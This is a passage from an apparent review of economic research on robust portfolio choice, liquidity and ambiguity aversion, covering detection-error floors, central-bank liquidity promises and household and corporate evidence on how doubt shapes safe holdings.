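The reference model in Balter and colleagues' working paper has independent returns. Maenhout's (2006) *Robust portfolio rules and detection-error probabilities for a mean-reverting risk premium* uses one in which the expected excess return rises and falls around a long-run average. An investor who trusts that model can have a reason to hold extra stocks as an intertemporal hedge.

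Maenhout found that robustness lowers the share of wealth held in risky assets but raises the proportion of that holding due to hedging. This proportion can rise even when the investor holds less stock for hedging. For example, an investor who trusts their model might put all their wealth into stocks, with 30 percentage points of that for hedging. If doubt lowered the total to 60% of wealth and the hedging part to 24 points, hedging would account for 40% of the stock holding instead of 30%, even though both the hedging and non-hedging parts had shrunk.

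The effect of doubt on the portfolio was also smaller than in a market with independent returns. When the expected return varies over time, the reference model is easier to distinguish from the worst-case model using data, so a given floor permits less doubt. The simple formula for the detection-error probability does not apply to this market, and Maenhout developed a method to calculate it from the Fourier transform of the likelihood ratio.

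The published version of Balter and colleagues' work, *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (*Journal of Finance*), also extends their analysis to a market where the ratio of expected excess return to volatility reverts to its mean. They examine how an investor would plan if that description of the market were wrong.

### Is the floor more than a convention?

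There is no statistical reason to single out 20% as the point where a fear becomes unreasonable. Balter and colleagues use 20% for their main results but also cite an earlier proposal of 10%. The choice greatly affects the reserve, as the next table shows for a baseline investor with 65 years of data who doubts only the average.

| Floor | Largest cut in expected return | Risky share |
|---|---|---|
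| 30% | 2.1 points | 69% |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 53% |
| 10% | 5.1 points | 30% |
| 5% | 6.5 points | 11% |

Lowering the floor from 20% to 10% reduces the risky share by 23 points, almost as much as raising θ from 0 to 1 does in the baseline example.

Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object to the usual order of steps, in which a researcher picks a penalty on entropy, solves the investor's problem, calculates the detection-error probability of the resulting worst case, and tries another penalty if that probability is too low. The acceptable penalty then depends on the problem, so the same person may need one penalty for a pension and another for a house purchase.

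Balter and Pelsser instead fix the set of plausible models before considering any decision. They imagine a future test that wrongly rejects the reference model 5% of the time. An alternative belongs to the set if this test would have less than an 80% chance of detecting it. This limits the distortion u to at most 2.48/√T, where T is the number of future years over which the investor expects the market to keep its present structure. They use a future test because the investor has already used past data to build the reference model, and those data cannot show later changes.

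With T = 65, this limit gives the baseline investor a risky share of 32%. It corresponds to a detection-error probability of about 11%, so the rule allows considerably more doubt than the 20% floor does. If the investor expects the market to keep its structure for less than about 29 years, the limit is large enough to wipe out the excess return, and the investor holds no stocks.

The 5% and the 80% are also conventions, and nobody can observe how long a market will keep its structure. Still, Balter and Pelsser's method lets readers see and dispute each of these choices before they know what portfolio each choice produces.

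Each of these rules only limits how much doubt is reasonable. An investor who could reasonably have a θ of 2.5 may actually have a θ of 0.5, or no doubt at all. Portfolios calculated at the 20% floor therefore show how large a reserve reasonable doubt could justify under that convention. Only evidence about real investors can show how much doubt they have.

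## Why the reserve is liquid, and what happens when everyone wants one

The baseline investor with θ = 3 keeps $51,800 of $100,000 in the safe asset. Neither Merton's nor Maenhout's model requires this money to be liquid, that is, available to spend immediately at little cost. Both models let investors trade every asset at any moment for free, so selling stocks to pay a bill is as easy as drawing on cash. The models therefore explain why a doubtful investor wants assets with a safe value, but not why anyone would accept a lower return on an asset because it is quick to sell.

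Many assets are safe or liquid but not both. A five-year deposit that forbids early withdrawals is safe but illiquid, while shares in a large company are liquid but can lose a third of their value in a year.

### What makes liquidity worth paying for

Suppose a household owns a $300,000 house and suddenly needs $10,000 for a new roof. If it had known the date and cost of the repair, it could have bought a bond that matured that day. If it could borrow cheaply against the house or sell a small part of it for a fair price, it wouldn't need savings in the bank. Liquid savings are worth holding at a lower return when needs are hard to predict, other assets are costly to sell and borrowing is limited.

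Economic models that include these obstacles produce a demand for liquid assets. Bayer, Luetticke and colleagues (2019) found in *Precautionary Savings, Illiquid Assets, and the Aggregate Consequences of Shocks* that when household incomes become riskier, households hoard liquid assets and cut both spending and illiquid investments. The extra return people require on illiquid assets depends on this need for self-insurance. In the model of *Monetary-Fiscal Interaction and the Liquidity of Government Debt* (2025), the extra return on capital over government debt disappears if everyone's consumption always changes by the same amount.

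Doubt about returns and difficulty in selling can both raise the premium on capital, but they affect portfolios differently. Ilut, Luetticke and Schneider (2024), in *HANK's Response to Aggregate Uncertainty in an Estimated Business Cycle Model*, used this difference to separate the two effects. Households in their model can trade bonds every period, but have only a 5% chance per period of being able to trade capital. They also doubt forecasts of the economy's productivity. Making capital harder to trade raises the ratio of liquid to illiquid wealth. More doubt raises total saving and the amount of capital, which lowers the ratio.

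By one estimate using data for 1985 to 2019, doubt accounts for 4.7 percentage points of the premium on capital and illiquidity for 1.4 points. Doubt is therefore the larger reason capital pays more than bonds, but it does not make households' wealth more liquid in the long run.

### The value of waiting for information

Keynes (1936) included a precautionary motive among the reasons for holding money. People keep some for sudden expenses and for good opportunities they can't foresee. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) formalized the flexibility that liquid assets provide and related its value to how much information a person expects to receive before choosing.

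Suppose an investor with $100,000 cares only about expected dollars. The investor can use the money to build a workshop this year or next, but can't sell the workshop until later. The workshop will be worth $130,000 if the town builds a new road and $90,000 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely. Cash earns nothing.

Building now gives an expected $110,000. If the investor holds cash until the town announces its decision next year, they can choose to build only if the road is coming. They then have either $130,000 or $100,000, which averages $115,000. Holding cash this year is therefore worth $5,000 more than building now, even though cash earns 0% and the workshop earns 10% on average.

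This advantage shrinks if next year's news is less reliable. The table shows the results when the forecast of the town's decision may be wrong.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Expected result of holding cash first | Gain over building now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $110,000 | $0 |
| 75% | $110,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $113,000 | $3,000 |
| 100% | $115,000 | $5,000 |

A forecast that is right 75% of the time has no value here. Even after an unfavorable forecast, the workshop is worth $100,000 on average, the same as cash, so the investor gains nothing by reacting.

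The advantage of cash also depends on how much it costs to undo the investment. If the investor could sell an unwanted workshop for $96,000 next year, building now would give an expected $113,000, and cash would be worth only $2,000 more. With a full refund, cash would have no advantage.

The investor in this example trusts the odds. Ambiguity can make waiting more or less attractive. Suppose the investor thinks the chance of a road is somewhere between 30% and 70%, and judges each plan by its worst case, which is 30% for both. Building now then gives $102,000 and holding cash first gives $109,000. The gain from waiting rises from $5,000 to $7,000 because cash protects against the road not being built, which the investor now gives more weight.

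Nishimura and Ozaki (2014), in *Liquidity Preference and Knightian Uncertainty*, reached the opposite conclusion in a model that extends Jones and Ostroy's idea to an infinite horizon. Their fund manager sees the return on today's investment before committing money and is unsure only about the returns on later investments. The equivalent in the workshop example is a buyer who promises to pay $112,000 for a workshop built now. An investor who trusts the even odds would refuse because waiting is worth $115,000, while one who fears a 30% chance would accept because waiting is worth only $109,000.

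Greater risk has the opposite effect in their model. If the workshop will be worth either $150,000 or $70,000, with equal chances, its average value is still $110,000, but waiting is now worth $125,000, because the investor gains more if the workshop does well and can still avoid investing if it does badly. Nishimura and Ozaki prove that more risk raises the return at which the manager is willing to invest, and so raises average cash holdings, while more ambiguity lowers both.

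Ambiguity therefore makes flexibility more valuable when investing exposes people to odds they are unsure of, and less valuable when investing lets them escape such odds. Buying stocks does not reveal what they will return, so a stock investor is more like someone who builds the workshop without a guaranteed price.

### When cash is doubtful too

The robust investors in Maenhout's model trust the safe rate completely. Real savers, though, know how many dollars they will have in a bank account but not what those dollars will buy.

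In *All wealth in assets is optimal under interest rate uncertainty*, Lin and Riedel (2019) study a maxmin investor who considers a range of interest rates possible. Their model has no money, so the rate is a real one, and doubt about it can represent doubt about inflation. An investor with savings in the safe asset fears that the rate will be low, while one who has borrowed fears that it will be high. Someone with exactly 100% of their wealth in stocks neither saves nor borrows at this rate, so they have no reason to fear either.

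The investor chooses this portfolio if the range of possible rates includes

μ − γσ²,

where μ is the lowest expected return on stocks that the investor considers possible and σ is the highest volatility. The baseline investor who trusts the estimates for stocks expects a total return of 8.11%. Subtracting 7.66% leaves 0.45%. If this investor thinks the safe rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1%, instead of exactly 0.72%, they put everything into stocks and keep no reserve.

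Doubt about stocks makes the reserve harder to eliminate. If the investor also fears that stocks will return 3.70 points less than estimated, the formula gives about −3.2% as the worst-case safe rate that would eliminate the reserve. A range of safe rates from −1% to 2% therefore reduces the reserve but does not eliminate it. The risky share rises from 48%, when the investor trusts the safe rate, to (4.41 + 1)/7.66, or 71%, and the reserve falls from 52% of wealth to 29%.

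Lin and Riedel's investor has only two assets, so money leaving one must go into the other. In *Portfolio Management with Stochastic Interest Rates and Inflation Ambiguity*, Munk and Rubtsov (2014) consider an investor who can hold stocks, bonds and cash and who doubts the model of inflation. The investor can't observe expected inflation but learns about it from past inflation and asset prices. They found that greater aversion to ambiguity can increase the share of wealth in an asset, unlike in models where the investor doubts only the assets' returns. In their numerical example, learning about inflation changed the portfolio more than aversion to ambiguity did.

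Long-term bonds can also serve as an intertemporal hedge, because their prices rise when interest rates fall. The investor in *Optimal Investment with Stochastic Interest Rates and Ambiguity* may leave the stock market because of ambiguity, but always holds bonds as a hedge against falling rates. Flor and Larsen (2014), in *Robust portfolio choice with stochastic interest rates*, let the investor doubt the expected returns on both stocks and bonds. Ambiguity again raised the demand for hedging, and doubt about stocks mattered more than doubt about bonds.

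Savers may also fear that an issuer of safe assets will fail. Caballero and Kurlat (2008), in *Flight to Quality and Bailouts*, report that by 15 September 2008 American investors considered even money market funds unsafe, though people normally use them as a substitute for bank deposits. The assets people treat as reserves therefore depend on which model they doubt, and can change within weeks.

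### What happens to prices

One investor can sell stocks to another, but investors as a group can't sell the stocks they own. If they all want to sell, prices have to change until investors are willing to keep the stocks.

Suppose that all investors are alike and that the only safe assets are loans between them. Every loan is one investor's asset and another's debt, so average safe holdings are zero and each investor must hold 100% of their wealth in stocks. Setting the risky share in Maenhout's formula to 100% gives

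excess return on stocks = (γ + θ)σ².

If γ is 3 and volatility stays the same, raising θ from 0 to 3 doubles the excess return that investors require. Doubt then changes only prices and creates no reserve. Maenhout finds that doubt raises the excess return on stocks and lowers the safe rate, and that reasonable parameters give an equity premium of 4% to 6%.

The baseline's excess return of 7.39% may therefore already include compensation for other investors' doubts. An investor can build a reserve in this market only by being more cautious than the others, who supply the safe asset by borrowing.

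*Robustness, Household Heterogeneity and Business Cycles* (2023) describes how households trade safe assets and risky capital when investment becomes riskier. Some households move strongly into safe assets, which pushes down the interest rate. Households in the middle of the wealth distribution borrow at the low rate and invest more in risky capital. Poorer households, whose wages have fallen, sell capital and borrow more.

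Small doubts can have large effects on prices. Ilut (2026), in *Ambiguity in Macroeconomics and Finance*, explains that the cost of a small known risk is proportional to the square of its size, while under maxmin the cost of a small doubt about the average is proportional to the doubt's size. Making a gamble ten times smaller divides the first cost by a hundred but the second only by ten.

Estimates differ on how much of the equity premium can be explained by doubt. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (Fan, He and Wu, 2025) assumes an investor who doubts the economy's growth rate and weighs both the best and worst cases. If risk aversion is above 1 and the worst case gets at least half the weight, more ambiguity lowers the safe rate and raises the equity premium. It also raises stock prices relative to dividends, again through the income effect, because investors who fear slow growth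 try to save more and bid up asset prices.

When Fan and colleagues fitted the model to consumption data for 1933 to 2022, they needed a risk aversion above 20 to match the premium, even with very strong ambiguity. The model's stock prices were also much less volatile than real ones. Doubt moves both returns in the direction Maenhout described, but this result makes it less likely that doubt explains the whole premium.

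Ilut and colleagues find that doubt plays a large role in business cycles when households own different amounts of capital. When doubt about productivity rises, rich households, who own most of the capital and earn relatively little from work, try to sell it. The price of capital falls and investment declines. In this model, changes in doubt account for 72% of the variation in investment. They account for only 7% in a version with a single representative household and no obstacles to trading. That household also worries about its wages, so it saves more, which offsets its wish to hold less capital.

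### When doubt about wages changes the interest rate

Extra saving can finance new machines and buildings instead of only bidding up the price of existing assets. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, study an economy in which households have uncertain wages, lend their savings to firms and can't borrow. The strength of doubt is one divided by the penalty on entropy.

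In their two-period example, each household saves out of its initial wealth and then earns an uncertain wage. The next table applies their formula to wages that are equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 times the average. It assumes logarithmic utility, a discount factor of 0.95, initial wealth of 0.5 units and a capital share of one third.

| Strength of doubt | Share of initial wealth saved | Interest rate over the whole period |
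|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 28.4% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 18.2% |

Doubtful households prepare for a low wage by saving more. Their saving gives firms more capital, so each additional unit produces less and the interest rate falls. These households can all build larger reserves at the same time, unlike the investors who could lend only to each other.

Ma and colleagues prove that more doubt always lowers the interest rate in their full economy if each year's income is independent of the last. If income is persistent, more doubt can raise the rate. They show why with a household that lives for three periods. In the second, it earns a wage of 1 or 1.56, with equal chances. In the third, it has a 25% chance of earning only 1. Otherwise it earns 9 after a low wage and 81 after a high one.

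At the level of wealth in the example, the household saves in the first period only if the chance of the low wage in its worst-case model is above 62.5%. With a doubt of 0.69, that chance is 64.2%, so the household saves. With a doubt of 1.10, it is 62.0%, so the household saves nothing. The stronger doubt makes the hoped-for income of 81 count for much less. This narrows the gap between the prospects of low and high earners, so the opponent gains less by making the low wage more likely.

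This reversal can occur only between two intermediate levels of doubt. Under the conditions Ma and colleagues consider, an economy with any doubt has a lower interest rate than the same economy with none.

### Everyone prepares to be last

Reserves matter more when people can't rely on being able to borrow. According to *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Credit Supply* (2025), banks that are averse to ambiguity charge more for loans and ration credit when inflation is uncertain. *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2008) explains how similar caution can spread through a financial market and waste the reserves people already have.

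In their model, many traders may suddenly need cash during a crisis. A first wave affects half of them, and a second wave, which may follow, affects the other half. Suppose, for example, that each trader has $100 million, that the first wave has a 20% chance, and that there is a 10% chance of both waves. Suppose also that traders have logarithmic utility from cash in a crisis and place no value on money left over afterwards.

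If traders have no doubts, they agree in advance to help whoever needs cash first. Traders in the first wave each receive $33 million from the others and have $133 million to spend, while those in the second wave have only $67 million. Every trader accepts this because the first wave is twice as likely as the second.

Now suppose something unfamiliar happens, such as an unexpected default. Traders still know how likely each wave is, and each knows they have a 15% chance of needing cash, but they no longer know whether they are likely to need it early or late. The average trader has a 10% chance of being in the first wave and a 5% chance of being in the second. A trader who fears being late, when others have used up the available cash, might plan for a 7.5% chance of being in each.

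With these chances, helping others first no longer seems worthwhile, so all the traders cancel their agreements and keep their own $100 million. If only the first wave comes, half of the traders run short while the other half hold cash they never need. Averaged over all traders, hoarding does as much harm in this example as losing about 5.5% of everyone's cash.

Each trader's fear is reasonable, but the fears can't all be correct. If every trader had a 7.5% chance of being in each wave, each wave would have a 15% chance of happening, but everyone knows that the chances are 20% and 10%. The traders don't notice any contradiction in their own plans because each decides only about their own cash.

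A central bank can improve the outcome even if it knows no more than the traders. It cares about the average trader, and doubts about who will be late cancel out in the average. Caballero and Krishnamurthy point out that any trader choosing a plan for the whole group would reach the same conclusion.

Suppose the central bank promises $20 million to each trader in the second wave. Traders who still plan for equal chances now want $110 million in either wave, so they can agree to give $10 million each to those who need cash first. The promise releases private money in the more likely, milder crisis, although the central bank pays only if the second wave arrives.

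If the central bank promised the $20 million to the first wave instead, traders would still have $110 million in either wave. But the central bank would pay in 20% of cases instead of 10%, doubling its expected cost. Traders would use the help to keep more of their own cash for the second wave, which is the hoarding the central bank wants to prevent. This is why Caballero and Krishnamurthy argue that the lender of last resort should act late. The promise must also be credible, because it works by reducing traders' fear of finding no cash left.

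The case for intervention depends on how one measures welfare. If planning for the worst case gives traders peace of mind, and only their own view of their prospects counts, hoarding is already the best outcome. Caballero and Krishnamurthy reply that intervention helps as long as what people actually consume also has some weight. Some traders may also know that they really are likely to be late. A small shift of cash towards the first wave would harm them, but much less than it would help the others.

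Hoarding in this model requires both doubt and a shortage of cash. Traders with enough cash for every emergency have no reason to worry about being last. Risk aversion alone, however strong, does not lead traders to hoard more than the central bank would choose. The model therefore predicts a rush for liquidity after unfamiliar shocks but not after equally large familiar ones.

Caballero and Krishnamurthy note that the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 alarmed markets, while large losses at another hedge fund, Amaranth, in 2006 had little effect. They attribute the difference partly to what traders had learned in 1998. The comparison fits their explanation but does not test it, because the two episodes differed in other ways and the model does not specify in advance which events will seem unfamiliar. They also propose reducing doubt before a crisis, for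 example by making the main traders' positions public.

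## What households, firms and experimental subjects do

Robust models predict that people who distrust their estimates hold fewer stocks and more safe assets, and under some conditions save more. To test this, researchers need to measure distrust separately from dislike of known risk. Most ask people to choose between bets with known and unknown odds, as Ellsberg did, and then look at what the same people own.

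The answers measure ambiguity aversion, a person's attitude to unknown odds, but not how unsure the person is about stock returns. Someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds but feels sure of the odds in the stock market won't avoid stocks for that reason, so even a good measure of ambiguity aversion may predict portfolios only loosely.

### How many people avoid unknown odds

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, gave 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, 50 investment problems each. In each problem, the subject divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The prices of the accounts changed from problem to problem. Subjects knew that one particular account had a one-third chance of paying and that the other two had a combined chance of two thirds, but not how that chance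 was split between them.

A subject could avoid ambiguity by putting the same number of tokens in each of the two accounts with unknown odds. With 30 tokens in each of these and 20 in the account with known odds, the payoff is 30 with probability two thirds and 20 with probability one third, however the odds are split between the first two accounts. Someone who dislikes only risk tends to even out all three accounts, while someone who dislikes ambiguity evens out the two with unknown odds more than any other pair. Ahn and colleagues used this difference to estimate the two attitudes separately for each person.

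In one portfolio-choice experiment, 10.4% of subjects were significantly ambiguity-averse and 2.6% were ambiguity-seeking. The choices of 64.3% did not differ significantly from ordinary expected utility, in which a person acts on a single set of probabilities. About a quarter of subjects gave too much or too little weight to bad outcomes even when they knew the odds. The 64.3% figure probably overstates how many people are indifferent to ambiguity, because 50 somewhat erratic choices per subject may not be enough to detect a mild aversion.

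In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same choices without assuming a particular utility curve. For each subject and model, they calculated the fraction of the budgets the subject would have to be wasting for the choices to fit the model. In the ambiguity model they tested, a subject can give extra weight to the worse or the better of the two doubtful accounts. In the rival model, the subject treats all three accounts as equally likely but need not maximize expected utility. The ambiguity model fitted better for 42.9% of subjects and the rival model for 44.8%, and the two tied for the rest.

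The 42.9% includes some subjects who seek ambiguity as well as those averse to it, and it counts subjects even if the ambiguity model fits them only slightly better. The best-fitting weights were mostly close to neutral, on the side of mild aversion. Still, allowing for ambiguity helps to describe behaviour. Expected utility explains the choices of only 28.6% of subjects if they are allowed to waste up to a tenth of their budgets. Using the better of the two other models for each subject raises this to 50%.

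Ambiguity aversion looks more common when the question is simpler. In *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016) surveyed 3,258 members of a panel representative of the US population. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with an unknown mix, and could win $15 if a purple ball came out. Of the respondents, 52% chose the known mix, 38% chose the unknown mix, and 10% were indifferent.

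Follow-up questions changed the number of purple balls in the known box until the respondent had no preference between the two boxes. Someone who is indifferent between the unknown box and a known 40% chance has an ambiguity aversion of 10 percentage points. The survey average was only 1.8 points, so the average American is almost neutral to ambiguity, but individuals differ greatly (the standard deviation was 21.3 points).

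Differences in people's attitudes to ambiguity weaken its effect on prices, because those who seek ambiguity buy some of the stocks that others avoid. When Dimmock and colleagues put their survey results into a model of the stock market, ambiguity attitudes raised the excess return on stocks, but by less than they would if everyone were averse to ambiguity.

### Stocks and safe assets in American households

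Dimmock and colleagues then compared each person's ambiguity aversion with the stocks they owned outside their retirement plans. Their controls included age, income, wealth, education, financial literacy, trust in other people and risk aversion. The next table gives the difference in each outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion.

| Outcome | Group | Average | Difference |
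|---|---|---|---|
| Owns any stocks | Everyone | 23% | −2.0 points |
| Owns any stocks | People with at least $500 in financial assets | 37% | −3.7 points |
| Share of financial assets in stocks | Stockholders | 51% | −4.0 points |
| Owns foreign stocks | Stockholders | 27% | −8.0 points |
| Owns stock in own employer | Employees | 5% | +1.4 points |
| Sold stocks in the 2008–2009 crisis | People who held stocks before it | 7% | +4.5 points |

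The first three rows are consistent with the robust models. Financial assets here include stocks, mutual funds, bonds, certificates of deposit, money market funds and bank accounts, so people with a smaller share in stocks have a larger share in assets that are mostly safer.

The effect on stockholders is modest. In the baseline market with γ = 3, a fall in the risky share from 51.4% to 47.4% corresponds to a rise in θ from about 2.6 to 3.1. Raising θ from zero to 3 cuts the baseline investor's share by 48 points, twelve times as much. The estimate is also imprecise, as it rests on 731 stockholders and is significant only at the 10% level.

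Errors in measuring ambiguity aversion probably make the estimates too small. Dimmock and colleagues asked two questions to check whether respondents' choices were consistent, and 30% contradicted their earlier choices on the first and 14% on the second. When the researchers dropped these people, the difference in stock ownership grew from 2.0 to 2.5 points. An earlier, smaller Dutch survey by some of the same researchers found no significant relation between ambiguity aversion and stock ownership, except among people who felt they knew little about future returns.

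The effect of ambiguity aversion on whether people own stocks at all is harder to reconcile with Maenhout's rule, under which a doubtful investor always holds some. A fixed cost of investing could make a small holding not worthwhile, but this explanation works best for people with little money, and in the survey ambiguity aversion mattered more among people with at least $500. This favours versions of robustness with a fixed limit on distortion, such as κ-ignorance, in which an investor with enough doubt holds no stocks.

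The crisis result links stock sales that respondents reported in May 2009 to their answers to the questions about boxes in the spring of 2012, so it assumes that selling stocks did not change those answers. Dimmock and colleagues think such a change unlikely. But if losses in the crisis made people more averse to unknown odds, the crisis would have caused some of the aversion that is meant to explain the sales.

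### French investors who take more risk

Bianchi and Tallon (2017), in *Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices*, used a large French financial company's monthly portfolio records for 511 clients from 2002 to 2011, rather than self-reported holdings. The clients held a popular investment contract that let them divide their money between bond funds with guaranteed capital and riskier funds made up mostly of stocks. In a 2010 survey, the same clients chose between lotteries with known and unknown odds, and Bianchi and Tallon used the answers to rank each client's ambiguity aversion from 1 to 4.

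More ambiguity-averse clients did not hold a significantly larger share in the guaranteed funds, and they were no less likely to own the riskier ones. Their returns were more volatile, with the standard deviation of monthly returns 0.04 percentage points higher for each step up the ambiguity-aversion scale, against an average of 0.48.

Ambiguity-averse clients' choice of risky funds explains the extra volatility. Their portfolios moved more closely with the French stock market than with the world market. A one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion widened the gap between these two sensitivities by about 30% of its average. General market movements also explained less of these clients' returns, which suggests that they diversified less.

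This behaviour makes sense if people dislike unknown odds more than they dislike risk. In Ahn and colleagues' experiment, a subject who puts 10 tokens in each account with unknown odds and 60 in the one with known odds faces no ambiguity but a lot of risk. In the simplest robust models, the safe asset is the only one the investor trusts, so avoiding ambiguity and avoiding risk lead to the same portfolio. Real investors can instead move towards risky assets they feel they understand.

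In the American survey, ambiguity-averse stockholders also preferred the familiar. They were less likely to own foreign stocks and more likely to own stock in their employer, a concentrated investment that can lose value just when they lose their jobs. Both results fit Uppal and Wang's argument that people invest in the risky assets they doubt least.

The extra risk paid off in the period Bianchi and Tallon studied. Each one-step increase in ambiguity aversion was associated with monthly returns about 0.012 percentage points higher, although ambiguity-averse clients did worse than others when markets fell. Ambiguity aversion need not make investors steadily poorer. Some theorists had assumed that it would, and so argued that such investors would eventually stop affecting prices.

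The survey lotteries involved no real money, and the researchers could ask only a few questions. The contracts were worth €32,700 on average, a small part of wealth for many clients, since clients' median total wealth was between €225,000 and €300,000. Everyone in the sample was already a client, so the data are poorly suited to studying why people stay out of the stock market. These weaknesses could hide a modest effect on safe holdings, but they don't explain why ambiguity-averse clients had more volatile portfolios.

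The two household studies also found different behavior after losses. The more ambiguity-averse French clients moved money from funds that had done well into funds that had done badly, which kept their risky share closer to a constant target. An investor who doubts only the average return would do the same. The more ambiguity-averse Americans were more likely to sell during the crisis, as Balter and colleagues' running budget would predict for an investor who also fears that bad returns will persist. The samples, measures and periods differ too much to show which pattern is more typical.

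### Life expectancy and past losses

Some researchers test robust models without asking anyone about unknown odds. Macaulay and Shi, in *Ambiguity Aversion, Portfolio Choice, and Life Expectancy*, predict that investors who would be hurt more by low stock returns will plan for a worse case, even when all investors are equally concerned that their model is wrong.

When returns are low, a person with more savings loses more dollars, but a person who expects to have little to spend suffers more from each dollar lost. The second effect is stronger when ψ is below 1, so fear declines as wealth rises under a constant penalty on entropy.

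Long life expectancy should go with fewer stocks among the young and more among the old. A young person who expects to live to 95 has to save more throughout working life, which puts more money at risk and leaves less to spend in the years just ahead. Both increase the fear of a low return. An older person who expects many more years also saves more, but will have more to spend in old age than someone who did not prepare for it. With ψ below 1, this makes a low return less painful.

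Macaulay and Shi tested this with the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which asks American households about their portfolios and how long they expect to live. The share of the portfolio held in risky assets was much higher for older people among those who expected long lives, but hardly changed with age among those who expected shorter ones. In a more detailed version of the model, the increase in lifespans that demographers project between 2019 and 2100 widens the gap in risky share between 80-year-olds and 35-year-olds by 26%.

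Rival explanations for why older people hold more stocks usually depend on how long a person has already lived. For example, an investor may become less doubtful after observing many years of returns. These explanations don't predict that expected future years should matter, which favours Macaulay and Shi's explanation. But they infer fear of a wrong model from a pattern in portfolios. People who expect long lives may also differ in health or career prospects, which can affect how much risk they take.

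Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel provide another indirect test in *Depression Babies* (2011), which used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock returns. Those who had experienced lower returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their money in them. Recent returns had a stronger influence than distant ones, especially on the young.

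Balter and colleagues' simulated investors also hold fewer stocks for decades after an early loss, but they do not revise their best estimate of returns. Malmendier and Nagel found that people with worse experiences also expected lower returns. This suggests that experience changes people's best estimates, unless respondents reported the return they plan for instead of the one they think most likely.

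### Company cash

Companies keep cash because they may not be able to borrow when they need money. Ambiguity can make this cash more or less valuable, depending on what the company would use it for.

Suppose a company that can't borrow has $10 million, which it can pay to its shareholders now or keep for a project next year. The project will be worth $16 million if it succeeds and $6 million if it fails. If both outcomes are equally likely, it is worth $11 million on average, $1 million more than the payout. If shareholders plan for a success rate of only 40%, the project is worth $10 million to them, and keeping the cash has no advantage.

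Now suppose the company has no project but faces a 10% chance of an unexpected $10 million bill next year. Without cash to pay it, the company must close a business worth $30 million. Paying the bill from the reserve saves a net $20 million, so the 10% chance adds $2 million on average to the value of the cash. Shareholders who plan for a 20% chance of the bill value this protection at $4 million. Doubt about existing income thus raises the value of cash, unlike doubt about future projects, which reduces it.

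In *Corporate Cash Holdings and Ambiguity Aversion*, Breuer, Rieger and Soypak (2017) model companies that hold cash to pay for future investments. The value of that cash depends on investors' attitude to uncertain returns. In their data, a company's cash was worth less when its investors were more ambiguity-averse, and managers responded by holding less of it.

Other studies compare periods of high and low uncertainty instead of investors with different attitudes. *The impact of ambiguity on managerial investment and cash holding* measures ambiguity about the economic outlook by how much professional forecasters disagree about company profits and by the premium investors pay for protection against volatile markets. When these measures are high, managers invest less and companies hold more cash. But Mollagholamali, Javadi and Al-Thaqeb, in *Corporate Cash Holdings, Agency Problems, and Economic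 Policy Uncertainty*, found that companies in 19 countries outside the United States hold less cash when economic policy is more uncertain, which they attribute to conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders.

These results don't contradict Breuer and colleagues, because a company's investors can become more uncertain without becoming more averse to uncertainty. The results are weak tests of robustness, because uncertain times bring more ordinary risk, tighter credit and fewer good investments, and each of these can change how much cash a company keeps.

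The manager's own attitude to ambiguity may also matter. In *Extrapolation Bias and Dynamic Liquidity Management*, Lee and Rivera (2019) model a manager who is indifferent to known risk but averse to ambiguity about the company's future income. The manager's worst-case model gives too much weight to recent results, so the manager acts as if recent trends will continue. In models with risk alone, more volatile income makes a company build up more cash before it pays dividends. Lee and Rivera find that ambiguity aversion affects both cash and the decision to raise new money differently, so a company's cash policy could in principle help distinguish its effects from those of risk.

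### The missing evidence on saving

These household studies and experiments provide little evidence on whether ambiguity-averse people save more. Dimmock and colleagues and Bianchi and Tallon measured how people divided their wealth, but did not relate ambiguity aversion to how much they spent. Ahn and colleagues' subjects had to allocate their whole budget in every round and could not save any of it.

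Even ordinary attitudes to risk predict liquid reserves poorly. The economist Hentschel found that cash holdings had no consistent relation to risk aversion, to the tendency to misjudge the weight of probabilities, or to a preference for learning about uncertain outcomes early.

A survey that related ambiguity aversion to saving would still face the problem that Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini identified, since a patient person and a doubtful one can save the same amount. An experiment could avoid this problem by varying whether the same person knows the odds of future income. Subjects could receive an income in each of two rounds and decide how much of the first to save. In some trials they would know the odds of a high second income, and in others they would not. Their patience would be the same in both, so any difference in saving would come from not knowing the odds.

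If the experimenter instead hid the odds of the return on savings, then in theory ambiguity-averse subjects with ψ below 1 would save more and those with ψ above 1 would save less. Comparing the two versions would also test whether doubt about income and doubt about returns affect saving in the different ways that robust models predict.

### Telling doubt from risk aversion

The American survey offers the clearest evidence that ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion. Both boxes offered the same $15 prize, so a person's dislike of risk affected the value of each equally and did not influence the comparison. Dimmock and colleagues also measured risk aversion separately, using known odds, which is the kind of evidence needed to distinguish Maenhout's robust investor from one with a higher γ.

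A strongly risk-averse stockholder should want foreign stocks, because they spread risk, and should avoid stock in their own employer. Ambiguity-averse Americans instead avoided foreign stocks and held their employer's. Risk aversion therefore can't explain their portfolios, and the bias towards domestic stocks in the French records makes it less likely that this result is an accident of one survey.

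Risk aversion and doubt are harder to separate in the total amount a household holds in stocks, because both should reduce it. The survey's measure of risk aversion also performed poorly. More risk-averse people were slightly more likely to own stocks, but only because of a few respondents who reported an extreme liking for risk. Without them, risk aversion had no significant relation to stock ownership. A measure this noisy can't show how much of a household's caution comes from risk aversion and how much from doubt.

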